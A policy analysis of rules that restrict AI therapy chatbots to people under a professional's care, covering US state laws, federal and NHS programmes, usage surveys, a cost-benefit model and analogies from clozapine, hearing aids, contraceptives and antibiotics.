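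The Illinois law does little about general-purpose chatbots, whose makers don't offer them as therapy, and it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A client may therefore discuss a panic attack with ChatGPT, which no therapist supervises, but not with a tool that their therapist can monitor and switch off. People who think any therapeutic conversation with an AI is harmful may accept this result, but for those mainly worried about the lack of supervision, the law restricts the wrong product.

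Nevada passed a similar law, AB 406, also in 2025. Companies may not claim that their AI can provide professional mental health care. They also may not offer an AI programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Licensed providers may not use AI to treat patients directly, but may use it for administrative work that they check. Penalties go up to $15,000.

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. Under HB 452, another 2025 law, a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before a person first uses it, again after a week without use, and whenever the person asks. The law also restricts advertising and stops companies from selling users' health information.

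A chatbot company that faces certain claims in Utah can defend itself by showing that it wrote, filed and followed a detailed safety policy. Among other things, the policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot. Utah rewards companies for using professional expertise, but doesn't require users to be under a professional's care. A therapist who helps design a chatbot can improve it for everyone, but won't notice when a particular user shows signs of trouble, such as not sleeping.

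California has mainly regulated what companies claim and how their chatbots respond to a crisis. AB 489 prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice when none is. SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship, to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal statements. Neither law requires users to have a therapist. The governor vetoed SB 903, another bill on AI and mental health, in 2026.

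State and federal rules can also conflict. Organisations in ACCESS must follow state law as well as Medicare's rules, so supervision that qualifies a product for Medicare payment may not make it legal in every state. For example, Limbic's place in the federal pilot doesn't obviously allow it to offer Unpacked in Illinois, where an AI that provides therapy by telephone is close to the kind of product legislators wanted to stop.

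### Britain and the psychologists

In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on treatments, recommended several digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety while researchers gathered more evidence. Its conditions come close to tethered access. A trained clinician must first assess the patient, and a therapist or other practitioner supports the patient during treatment. The NHS can offer the therapies through its Talking Therapies programme once they meet medical device rules and NHS digital standards.

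English patients can refer themselves to Talking Therapies without already having a therapist. As with ACCESS, the service that offers the software also supplies the human professional. But NICE was evaluating structured programmes, and the same conditions might need more staff time if the NHS applied them to a chatbot that writes its own replies.

Professional bodies can influence therapists without any new law. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to rely on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps in place of care from a qualified professional, and urged clinicians to ask patients whether they use these tools. Unlike most of the supervision rules above, the advice applies to ChatGPT as well as to purpose-built tools. But it doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot without supervision, and people without a clinician won't be asked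 about their use.

The table compares how these rules and recommendations treat a professional's involvement.

| Rule or advice | Effect | What it means for the professional | Does it create tethered access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's discussion paper | None yet | Suggests distinguishing supervised from autonomous action | No |
| TEMPO | Requires | The device must be part of clinician-supervised care | Yes, for unauthorised devices in the pilot |
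| ACCESS | Requires and rewards | A physician oversees care, and an outside clinician can bill for reviewing updates | Yes, within the programme |
| Illinois law | Bans | A professional can't let an AI conduct therapeutic conversations, even under supervision | No |
| Nevada law | Bans | A provider can use AI for administration but not for direct treatment | No |
| Utah law | Permits and rewards | Therapists' involvement in development can help a company defend itself | No |
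| California's AB 489 and SB 243 | Permit | Companies can't falsely imply that a licensed professional is involved | No |
| NICE's conditions | Require | A clinician assesses the patient and a practitioner provides support | Yes, within the NHS programme |
| American Psychological Association's advisory | Recommends | Clinicians should ask about chatbot use | No |

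## Who is shut out, and what do they use instead?

Medicare's ACCESS programme and the NHS provide a professional along with the software, but under Grow Therapy's rule, someone who wants the coach must first find a Grow therapist.

Many people who might benefit from such a tool have no therapist. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and addiction, estimates that 54.6 million adults had a mental illness in 2025 and that 26.8 million of them (49%) got no treatment that year. About a third of the 18.2 million adults with a serious mental illness went untreated, as did 42% of the 3.7 million adolescents with major depression.

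The number without a therapist is even higher. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) counts medication, telehealth and hospital stays as treatment, and includes any treatment in the past 12 months. Someone who takes an antidepressant prescribed by a family doctor counts as treated, and so does someone who stopped therapy ten months ago. A rule that accepts any treating professional would admit the first person, but one that requires a therapist would exclude both.

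### Too few professionals

At the end of 2025, areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals covered 137.1 million Americans, according to *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. That total may count some people twice, since the figure for Wyoming (967,000) is larger than the state's population.

The official standard is also very low. An area generally counts as short of professionals if it has at least 30,000 people per psychiatrist, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. If the shortage areas hired the 6,800 practitioners they need to lose the label, they would still have only about one psychiatrist per 30,000 people.

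These areas have 27% of the practitioners they need to meet the standard. The share is 6% in West Virginia and 52% in New Jersey. It is 23% in Illinois and 21% in Nevada, the two states with the strictest laws against AI therapy.

Where people live, what they can afford and whether therapists have openings all affect who can get therapy. Online sessions may help someone in rural West Virginia, but not someone in Manhattan who can't afford a therapist. Healthcare Brew's *As AI therapy grows, clinicians try to chart a path forward* cites a 2024 survey in which 53% of psychologists had no openings for new patients. In Britain, where the NHS doesn't charge for therapy, an estimated 1.8 million people are waiting for mental health services.

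Poorer countries have far fewer professionals. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* reports that about half the world's population lives in countries with one psychiatrist for every 200,000 or more people. It also cites a World Health Organization survey in which 35.5% to 50.3% of serious cases in rich countries had gone untreated for a year, and the share was much higher in poorer countries. If a company applied Grow's rule worldwide, hardly anyone in the poorest countries could use its tool.

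### People who don't want a therapist

Most untreated adults aren't looking for treatment. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don’t Lie* reports that of the 29.5 million adults with an untreated mental illness in 2024, only 21%, or about 6.2 million, felt they needed treatment they weren't getting. Among untreated adolescents with depression, the share was 42%.

Even people who feel they need treatment often go without it for reasons other than money. In the 2025 survey, 73% of this group thought they should have been able to handle the problem alone, 61% thought treatment would cost too much, nearly half weren't ready to start, and 45% didn't know how or where to get help. People could give several reasons, so paying for therapy would remove only one obstacle for many of them.

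Shame is another obstacle to therapy. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) studied 395 users of Ash who had written about therapy or why they had avoided it. About 24% mentioned cost or insurance, 19% shame or stigma, and 17% difficulty getting an appointment or finding a suitable therapist.

Ash users who mentioned shame rated it as more helpful than other users did, but only if they had already seen a mental health professional. Perhaps they knew from experience how hard it was for them to talk to one. Users who mentioned cost had about 70% more sessions than others. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker or have ties to it, and people who dislike an app rarely stay to answer its surveys. Still, the results suggest that some people use an AI because they can't get a therapist, and others because they would rather not talk to one.

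Other people worry about what a therapist might write down or report. An AI may not solve that problem, since a court may be able to obtain the chats. But a tethered tool adds a person who can read them, which is what these users want to avoid.

### The argument over fairness

The restriction gives the safer tool to people who already have help. A client with a therapist also gets the coaching tool, while someone who can't afford a therapist is left to use ChatGPT unsupervised.

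Several experts have made parts of this argument about state bans, which exclude even more people. Nicholas Jacobson, Therabot's developer, accepts that legislators want to protect people, but says that "the traditional system right now is really failing folks" (Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*). Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association thinks that chatbots with a scientific basis and human monitoring could help people before they reach a crisis, but says that none is on the market yet.

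Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, rejects the idea that chatbots can make up for a shortage of therapists. He told Shastri that offering a bot to people with real mental health problems or suicidal thoughts is "such a privileged position". On this view, richer people will keep their therapists and poorer people will get a cheaper, riskier substitute. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, takes a middle position in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*. He calls care "too often unaffordable" and says AI could help close the gaps, but as a complement to clinicians.

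If chatbots seem good enough, governments and insurers may also feel less pressure to pay for human care. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe what they would otherwise have spent. But it is plausible, since the low payment rates in Medicare's ACCESS programme already encourage companies to replace clinicians' time with software.

Both sides have something to gain. Slingshot wants to sell Ash, and Illinois's governor said the state's law would protect both patients and the jobs of behavioural health providers, according to AEI's *Illinois bans AI therapy*.

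Hillman's argument is a good reason to fund more therapists, but a weaker reason to refuse someone an AI tool before those therapists exist, because a restriction doesn't pay for anyone's care. If poorer patients who are shut out would use ChatGPT instead, they still get the riskier substitute that Hillman fears. His argument is more convincing if they would look for human help instead, or if the purpose-built tool is dangerous without supervision.

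### Who already uses chatbots for support

KFF (2026) found that 16% of American adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, including 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults. The share was also higher among Black and Hispanic adults than among white adults, and about three times as high among people under 30 as among those 50 and older.

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, about 35% of whom said they used AI for mental health concerns in a typical week. The sample came from a commercial online panel, whose members may use AI more than other people, so the differences between groups are more informative than the overall rate.

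| Experience with a mental health professional | Share who used AI weekly | Share of all weekly AI users | Saw professionals less often since starting to use AI | Saw them more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing one now | 43% | 27% | 16% | 26% |
| Only in the past | 39% | 53% | 35% | 9% |
| Never | 24% | 20% | Not asked | Not asked |

A rule requiring current professional care would exclude 73% of these AI users. Most of those excluded would be former patients, some of whom may have finished treatment successfully and just want a tool to help them stay well.

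The last two columns are weak evidence that AI replaces therapy. People who have stopped seeing a therapist would report seeing one less often whether or not they used ChatGPT. Among people still in care, more said they had seen professionals more often since using AI than said less often. About half of the heaviest users with experience of therapy said they saw professionals less often, but there were only 83 such users.

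Young people show a similar pattern. McBain and colleagues found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% in the team's previous survey, which used slightly different wording. Their figures imply that about 70% of these users had not talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, though some may have been seeing a counsellor.

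### Why they use them

People turn to AI for health information more often for speed than because of cost. In KFF's survey, 65% of those who had used it for any kind of health information said wanting a quick answer was a major reason, while 19% said the same about being unable to afford a provider and 18% about not having a regular one.

A Gallup survey found somewhat more concern about cost. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that about four in ten users wanted help outside business hours and three in ten didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit. About two in ten had felt dismissed by a provider, and a similar share were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

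Embarrassment or something like it mattered more than money to the Belgian students in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. Of these students, 47% used a chatbot because they found it easier to talk to than a real person, 33% because it was anonymous, and 19% because of its low price.

A therapist can't be available at two in the morning, so even people in care have a reason to use a chatbot. A tool restricted to people in care can answer them just as quickly as a general chatbot. People without a therapist lose access to this purpose-built tool, but they can still get equally fast answers from ChatGPT.

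### What happened when Ash withdrew

After Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, the app Ash blocked users in the state, while another app, Earkick, stayed available and called its chatbot a self-care tool. This should have been a good test of what people switch to, but no one appears to have published data on what Ash's Illinois users did next, or on users in any other state that lost an app.

The closest evidence comes from Britain, where Slingshot withdrew its AI well-being app, Ash, in January 2026 because the company was unsure how regulators would classify it. A month or two later, Slingshot emailed 7,415 randomly chosen former users to ask where they had turned for support. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers.

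Of those who answered, 27% relied mainly on general-purpose chatbots for support, 26% had sought no support, and 16% relied mainly on friends, family or a partner. Only 8% relied mainly on a private therapist and 5% on the NHS. A few people used software that hid their location to keep using Ash.

Most people who switched to a general-purpose chatbot cited instant access (78%) and cost (74%) as reasons. Only 18% said they found it more helpful than the alternatives. In written comments, 62 people called general-purpose AI worse than Ash, often because it forgot earlier conversations or agreed too readily, and 43 found it about as good or acceptable.

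Sixty per cent said their access to support had got worse since Ash left, and 42% said they had felt worse than usual over the past month. But 26% had felt better than usual, and nobody surveyed similar people who had kept the app. Some may have felt worse for reasons unrelated to Ash, especially as the survey took place in late winter.

Only 393 people answered the survey, or 5.3% of those invited. They had used Ash for a median of 10 sessions, compared with 2 for those who didn't reply, so they probably missed it more. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot, which would like to return to Britain. The survey didn't establish how many people had a therapist before Ash's withdrawal, so some of the 13% who relied mainly on professional care may already have been in treatment. On the other hand, someone who joined an NHS waiting list in February might still have been waiting in March.

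Despite these problems, the survey gives little reason to expect that most people who lose an AI tool will turn to a professional. Even if all the professional care was new, about four times as many people either relied mainly on a general-purpose chatbot or sought no support. A rule like Grow's would have somewhat different effects, because people in care could keep the tool and others could regain access by finding a therapist.

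### Can a chatbot bring people into care?

An AI tool that is open to people without a professional can also help them find one. Limbic Access, a chatbot on the websites of some NHS Talking Therapies services, refers people to those services but doesn't provide therapy. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* explains that the chatbot collects a person's contact details, symptoms and questionnaire scores, then attaches them to a referral for the service's staff.

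In 2024, Habicht and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of 28 services. Half adopted a chatbot and half did not, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*. Referrals rose by 15% in the services with the chatbot and by 6% in the others.

The increase was larger among groups that often have trouble getting care. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the researchers' own account of the study, reports that referrals rose by 29% among ethnic minorities, including 40% among Black people and 39% among Asian people. Referrals rose by 179% among non-binary people, though probably from a small number.

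Patients' comments suggested that one attraction was not having to deal with a human at first. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* similarly found that bisexual and gender-minority patients preferred to refer themselves because it felt more anonymous and spared them from judgement.

Some of the benefit may come from letting people refer themselves, with or without AI. *Improving access to psychological therapy* describes an early NHS experiment in Newham, in east London, where Black people made up 22.2% of self-referrals and 15.9% of referrals from family doctors. But the comparison services in the Limbic study also accepted self-referrals, through ordinary web forms, so the chatbot seems to have added some benefit beyond self-referral.

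The researchers, several of whom work for the company that sells the chatbot, didn't assign services to it at random. No independent team appears to have repeated the study. A referral also doesn't always lead to treatment. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that in South London, most ethnic minority groups were less likely than white British people to get an assessment after a referral and to start treatment after an assessment. Wigmore's *City academic authors Nature Medicine article* reports that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, called for research into whether better access leads to good treatment.

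A referral chatbot can work only if people who don't yet have a professional can use it. A health service could leave its referral chatbot open to everyone and restrict its therapy chatbot to patients. That would exclude fewer people in the long run, as long as the service had enough staff to see the people referred.

### Providing a professional to people who have none

The restriction would exclude fewer people if someone other than a personal therapist could fill the professional's role. The table estimates the staff needed to cover the 6.2 million American adults who had an untreated mental illness in 2024 and felt they needed treatment. It assumes each full-time worker spends 1,500 hours a year on users' care and, for simplicity, that every hour costs $72, although doctors would cost more and peer supporters less.

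| Who provides the human contact | Time per user | Full-time staff needed | Cost per user | Does a real relationship remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A therapist | 20 one-hour sessions | 83,000 | $1,440 | Yes |
| A shared pool of clinicians | 2 hours a year | 8,300 | $144 | Only if the user usually deals with the same person |
| A trained supporter or peer | 1 hour over about two months | 4,100, plus clinicians for backup | $72 | Yes, but a short one |
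| A primary care doctor | Two 20-minute visits | 2,800 | $48 | Yes, if the patient keeps the same doctor |
| A remote assessor | One 30-minute call | 2,100 | $36 | No |

These are minimum figures, because they leave out training, management and night shifts. They also leave out people who don't feel they need treatment but might still want an AI tool.

Some companies already use **a shared pool** of clinicians. Limbic employs clinicians to supervise its telephone therapist, and Ash's clinicians review users whom the software flags as in crisis or delusional. The pool in the table would need more people than the 6,800 practitioners that the official shortage areas lack, but it could hire counsellors and social workers as well as psychiatrists. If a different person reads each alert, though, nobody will notice when a user changes slowly over several months.

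**Primary care doctors** may already know a patient's history and medication. They and other primary care providers handled 32% of mental health office visits in the United States between 2012 and 2014, according to HRSA's *Behavioral Health Workforce Brief 2025*. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Primary care provider gaps ranked by state* reports that 92.3 million people live in areas short of primary care, and that these areas need another 15,604 practitioners.

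Some groups are also less likely to talk to their doctor. *How can we successfully recruit depressed people?* reports on a British depression trial in which 36% of Black participants and 40% of Asian participants had not consulted their family doctor, compared with 20% of white participants. The numbers were small, but requiring a doctor's involvement could reproduce the inequality that self-referral reduces.

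**Trained supporters** could include community health workers and people who have recovered from similar problems. The table's figure of one hour comes from the Australian trial in which a clinic manager supported people taking an internet course. An AI tool that people use all year would probably need more time. Peer support is already widespread in addiction care, where 1.6 million Americans had help from a peer supporter or recovery coach in 2025, according to the Addiction Policy Forum.

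Peers may also hear things that patients keep from clinicians, as the worker who found out about the chatbot Noah did. But a peer needs a clinician they can call when someone is in danger. Frederic Reamer told ClearHealthCosts that some companies now sell AI tools that do the peer's job too, so this cheaper form of human contact may become scarcer.

**School staff** could do the same for teenagers. In a school of 1,000 pupils who use chatbots at the rate McBain's team found, about 82 would ask one for mental health advice at least once a month. Ten minutes a week with each would take nearly 14 hours, more than a third of a full-time job. The relationship could be good because staff see pupils almost every day, but it would stop for the summer. Many teenagers also wouldn't want their school to know.

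**A short remote assessment** needs the fewest staff. It could catch some people with obvious psychosis or mania before they start. But if the assessor never speaks to the user again, the assessment is closer to a one-off prescription than to tethered access. Repeating the call every three months would create a relationship of sorts, but would take as much time as the shared pool.

All five options require users to tell another person that they want help. These options could reach many people who can't afford a therapist or live far from one, but not someone who opened the app to avoid talking to a person.

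## When does the restriction prevent more harm than it causes?

A restriction helps people who would otherwise use the tool alone and now use it with a professional watching, but it hurts people who have no professional and would have benefited from the open version. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many people are in each group and how much each person gains or loses.

### A simple model

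This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It measures value in arbitrary points per person, after subtracting any harm.

- **c** is the share of would-be users who have a professional.
- **u** is the share of those people who would use an open tool unsupervised.
- **S**, **O** and **G** are the average values of the supervised tool, the same tool under open access, and a general-purpose chatbot.
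- **k** is the share of excluded people who turn to that chatbot. The rest use nothing, which counts as zero.

The restriction wins if:

c × u × (S − O) > (1 − c) × (O − k × G)

The left side is the gain to people in care who switch from unsupervised to supervised use. The right side is the loss to people without a professional, who lose access to the open tool and have, at best, a general-purpose chatbot instead.

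Suppose c = 0.4, u = 0.5, S = 5, G = 1 and k = 0.6. If the open tool is worth 3 points (O = 3), the gain from the restriction is 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.40 and the loss is 0.6 × (3 − 0.6) = 1.44, so open access is better. If the open tool is worth only 1 point, the gain is 0.80 and the loss is 0.24, so the restriction is better. The gain and loss are equal when O = 1.7. In this example, the restriction prevents more harm than it causes only if the tool loses more than about two-thirds of its value without supervision.

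The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | The restriction wins if O is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| 27% of would-be users have a professional, not 40% | 1.3 |
| Only 10% of people in care would use the open tool unsupervised, not 50% | 0.9 |
| The general-purpose chatbot does more harm than good (G = −1) | 0.8 |
| The supervised tool is worth 10 points, not 5 | 3.0 |

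The 27% comes from the survey by Ueda and colleagues, in which that share of weekly AI users were seeing a mental health professional. The third row matters because a company could persuade most clients in care to let their therapist supervise the tool, and so get most of the restriction's benefit without excluding anyone. The fourth row shows that the more dangerous ChatGPT is, the weaker the case for refusing people a safer tool, as long as many of them would use ChatGPT instead.

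Nobody has measured O for an AI therapist. For fixed internet courses, unguided treatment gave about three-quarters as much benefit as guided treatment, when each was compared with a waiting list. If the same were true of an AI therapist, O would be about 3.8 and open access would clearly be better, but a chatbot can do harm that a fixed course can't.

### What the model leaves out

An average can hide rare catastrophes. Suppose the open tool is worth 3 points to almost everyone but leads to a death, counted as −13,000 points, for 1 user in 10,000. Its average value falls to about 1.7, enough to remove the advantage of open access. No trial of AI therapy so far could detect a risk that small.

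The model also leaves out **fairness**. It counts a point of benefit to someone with a weekly therapist the same as a point to someone who can't find one. Giving more weight to people without care would favour open access.

**Harm to others** doesn't appear either, though a user whose delusion worsens may frighten or hurt their family.

Finally, the values change over time. A better model could raise O within months, and a careless update could lower it immediately. The case for the restriction would be stronger if some excluded people found a therapist to get the tool, and weaker if some people in care used ChatGPT rather than let their therapist read their chats.

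### Clozapine: useful monitoring, costly enforcement

Regulators have removed or relaxed professional requirements for several other health products. Akili's switch to over-the-counter sales changed too many things at once to be a good test, but the evidence on some drugs and devices is better.

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other treatment. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. American rules therefore required regular blood tests from 1989. Under the latest version, patients needed a test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. Prescribers and pharmacies had to be certified, and patients had to be registered.

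This was much closer to tethered access than an ordinary prescription is, because on paper a patient could keep getting the drug only if a professional kept monitoring them.

The blood tests seem to save many lives. The FDA review *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione et al., 2024) reported that 35% to 44% of severe cases were fatal without monitoring, compared with 6% or less with it. If 1% of users develop the condition, about 40 per 10,000 users would die without monitoring and at most 6 with it. The figures for unmonitored patients come from Finland in the 1970s, so hospitals today would probably save more of these patients.

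Blood monitoring doesn't appear to prevent severe neutropenia in people taking clozapine. According to a statement by European experts, *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, the condition was equally common in studies from before and after monitoring began. The tests help because they let doctors stop the drug before an infection becomes fatal.

But the rules may also have kept people from a valuable drug. About 148,000 Americans got clozapine from an outpatient pharmacy in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that resisted other treatment. In a two-year trial among patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or went to hospital to prevent an attempt, compared with 32% on another antipsychotic. In a survey of 196 physicians, 77% considered the blood tests necessary, but 60% said the safety requirements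 had often delayed treatment.

The FDA never fully enforced the programme. In 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would lose access if pharmacies required an up-to-date test result in the system. Exceptions to the rules let 64,208 patients get the drug, according to a correction to the agency's briefing document (FDA, 2024). About 20% of new users had no recorded blood test in their first six months, so the rules didn't guarantee monitoring.

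In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that documenting test results through the programme was not necessary for safe use (Healio, 2024). In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting anyone to take part, and in June it formally ended the programme. It still recommends the same blood tests, and patients still need a prescription (FDA, 2025).

Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, examined the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New clozapine prescriptions rose from an average of 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month to 15.0. The increase was gradual, perhaps partly because pharmacies had been free to ignore the checks since 2021.

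That increase may be misleading. New prescriptions fell from 154 to 140 a month, while the number of patients in the database who could have started clozapine fell by about a third. If the patients who disappeared from the records were less likely to need clozapine, the rate would have risen even if doctors hadn't changed their behaviour. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure deaths or infections, so it can't show whether ending the programme did more good than harm.

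Still, the FDA treated monitoring separately from refusal, keeping the advice to test but dropping the rule that could block access to the drug.

### Hearing aids: little lost without a professional

Until a few years ago, Americans could get a hearing aid only after consulting a credentialed dispenser. Only about 20% of adults who could benefit used one, according to *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid*, De Sousa and colleagues' report on a South African trial. People with mild to moderate hearing loss can now buy one over the counter and adjust it themselves.

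Hearing aid trials have tested whether a professional's involvement improves results. In the largest, Humes and colleagues randomly assigned 584 adults to have an audiologist fit their hearing aids or to use one of two self-fitting methods, with the same devices in every group. The review *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors* reports that neither self-fitting method was meaningfully worse than audiologist fitting after six weeks or six months. In De Sousa's trial of 64 adults, self-fitting and professional fitting also worked about equally well at six weeks.

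*Self-Fitting Versus Professional-Fitting Hearing Aids* (Albazee, Alismail and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all seven trials, with 1,092 people, and found almost no difference between the two kinds of fitting in the benefit patients reported (effect size 0.01). The confidence interval ran from −0.44 to 0.46, so either kind could still be noticeably better. When the reviewers left out De Sousa's trial, they found that people with professionally fitted aids were more satisfied and used them more.

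These trials test supervision better than anything available for AI therapy, because they compared the same device with and without a professional. But researchers checked participants' hearing first, so the trials don't show how often someone shopping alone would mistake severe hearing loss or an ear disease for a mild problem.

### Contraceptive pills: the cost of repeated permission

Women in El Paso, Texas, could get contraceptive pills from a local clinic or buy them without a prescription across the border in Mexico. *Continuation of prescribed compared with over-the-counter oral contraceptives* (Potter, McKinnon and colleagues, 2011) followed 532 clinic users and 514 pharmacy users for nine months. At any given time, clinic users were about 60% more likely than pharmacy users to stop taking the pill.

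The difference disappeared among clinic users who had received six or more packs at once. The problem therefore seems to have been having to return for more pills, and probably not clinic contact itself. The women weren't randomly assigned, and those willing to cross a border for pills may have been more determined to take them. Still, an AI tool that locks whenever a client misses an appointment could lose users in the same way.

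The clinics did screen out some women at risk from combined pills, but far from all. These pills contain oestrogen and can be dangerous for some women, such as those with high blood pressure. In a related study of about 1,000 women in El Paso, *Contraindications to combined oral contraceptives among over-the-counter compared with prescription users*, Grossman, White and colleagues (2011) found that 13% of pharmacy users and 9% of clinic users had conditions for which the risks usually outweigh the benefits. Conditions that rule the pills out completely affected 7% of pharmacy users and 5% of clinic users, a difference that could be due to chance.

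Grossman and colleagues suggested starting over-the-counter sales with progestin-only pills, which are unsafe for fewer women. In 2023 the FDA approved one, Opill, for sale without a prescription. In a study of 883 people who used this type of pill as if they had bought it over the counter, 85% reported taking it correctly on at least 85% of days, according to *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel*.

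Opill appears to reach people whom the prescription rule left out. Rodriguez, Burns and colleagues surveyed 986 pill users for *Over-the-Counter Oral Contraceptive Use and Initiation of Contraception* (2025). Of the Opill buyers, 31.6% had no health insurance, compared with 3.5% of prescription users. After adjustment for age and other differences, Opill buyers were 31.8 percentage points more likely to have started the pill after using no modern contraception. That comparison exaggerates Opill's effect, because three-quarters of the prescription users were already on a pill, patch or ring and many were probably getting a refill. Even so, 84 of the 320 Opill buyers had been using no method at all.

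### Antibiotics: a rule that protects other people

Someone who takes an antibiotic they don't need can help resistant bacteria spread and infect other people. A prescription rule can therefore be justified even if it keeps the drug from some patients who would have been better off with it.

Brazil and Mexico had long required prescriptions for antibiotics, but pharmacies often ignored the rules. *Country data on AMR in Brazil* cites a study estimating that 46% of the country's antibiotic sales were made without a prescription. Both countries began enforcing their rules in 2010. *Impact of Over-the-Counter Restrictions on Antibiotic Consumption in Brazil and Mexico* (Santa-Ana-Tellez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2013) compared antibiotic sales before and after enforcement began, using sales of blood pressure drugs to account for other changes in the market.

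Antibiotic sales fell at once by 1.35 daily doses per 1,000 people in Brazil, about a sixth of earlier winter use, and by 1.17 in Mexico, about an eighth. If nearly half of Brazil's sales really had been without a prescription, most of those buyers must have found a prescriber or a pharmacy that still ignored the rule. In Mexico, doctors' offices opened inside or next to pharmacies, and market consultants recommended them as a way to protect antibiotic sales. American telehealth companies offer a similar shortcut to prescription apps.

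Jacobs, Robertson and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the impact of law enforcement to reduce over-the-counter (OTC) sales*, reviewed 15 studies of such rules. Chile had the largest immediate fall in sales, 5.56 daily doses per 1,000 people, after it combined enforcement with a public campaign and involved pharmacists in the design. Sales later rose again. One Brazilian study found that resistance in a common gut bacterium kept growing after sales fell, though its resistance data came from a single hospital. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that strict enforcement can cut off care for poor and rural people who go to pharmacies first.

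One reason to restrict antibiotics is that misuse harms other people. That argument is weaker for an AI therapist, which mostly puts its own user at risk. It would apply more strongly to a tool that helped a user plan violence or harass a former partner.

### What made a requirement worthwhile

The table compares the four cases with an AI therapist. The last row is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections.

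| | How severe is the main harm? | Can a professional detect it? | Is there time to act? | Can people judge whether it suits them? | What do people use if refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clozapine | Can be fatal | Yes, with a blood test | Usually, if tests are frequent | No | Drugs that work less well for them |
| Hearing aids for mild to moderate loss | Usually mild | Yes, by testing the fit | Plenty | Often | Usually nothing |
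| Contraceptive pills | Rarely serious, but worse with combined pills | Partly, with questions and a blood pressure check | Yes, before the first pack | Often, with a checklist | Condoms or nothing |
| Antibiotics | Serious, partly for other people | Partly, by examining the patient | Usually | Often not | Another pharmacy or a quick prescription |
| AI therapist | Usually mild, rarely fatal | Only if someone sees the right messages | From minutes to months | Often with mild depression, but much less with psychosis | Often a general-purpose chatbot or nothing |

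The severity of a harm doesn't by itself justify requiring professional care. Clozapine can kill, but supervision helps because a cheap test gives doctors a clear warning and the obvious response is to stop the drug. A therapist has no equivalent test for a growing delusion.

Clozapine's risk is also highest early in treatment. In *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, a study of 8,263 patients, the rate of serious neutropenia among new users fell from 2.45 per 100 patients in the first year to 0.27 in the second. That supports close monitoring at first and much less later.

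The risk from an AI therapist could rise with use, because chatbots can get worse over long conversations and dependence takes time to develop. A company that supervised new users in the same way would need to know when serious problems usually start before it could safely reduce supervision.

The hardest condition to meet may be that people can judge their own needs. A woman can learn from a machine in a pharmacy that she has high blood pressure, but someone becoming manic may feel better than ever and answer every screening question as if nothing were wrong. That is a good reason to have someone else assess people with warning signs, but a weak reason to turn away everyone with mild anxiety.

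### Restricting functions, not people

A company could open the low-risk parts of its tool to everyone and reserve the riskier parts for people under a professional's care. Anyone could use it to learn about sleep, practise a breathing exercise, prepare for a difficult conversation or find a therapist. Only supervised users could use it to work through traumatic memories, discuss changes to their medication or get help with psychotic symptoms.

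The model can include this policy. Let L be the value of the limited version to people without a professional, and assume that they all use it while people in care use the full version under supervision. The policy beats the full restriction if L is greater than k × G, which is only 0.6 in the example. It beats open access if:

c × u × (S − O) > (1 − c) × (O − L)

If the full open tool is worth 3 points, the limited version must be worth more than about 2.3, which is demanding because it means keeping over three-quarters of the full tool's value. But if the full open tool is worth only 1 point because its riskier functions often do harm, removing those functions could make the limited version worth more than the full one, and the policy would then beat both alternatives.

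US rules for contraceptives and hearing aids already work roughly like this. People can buy a progestin-only pill without a prescription, but not a combined pill. They can fit their own hearing aids for mild to moderate hearing loss, while more complicated cases go to a professional.

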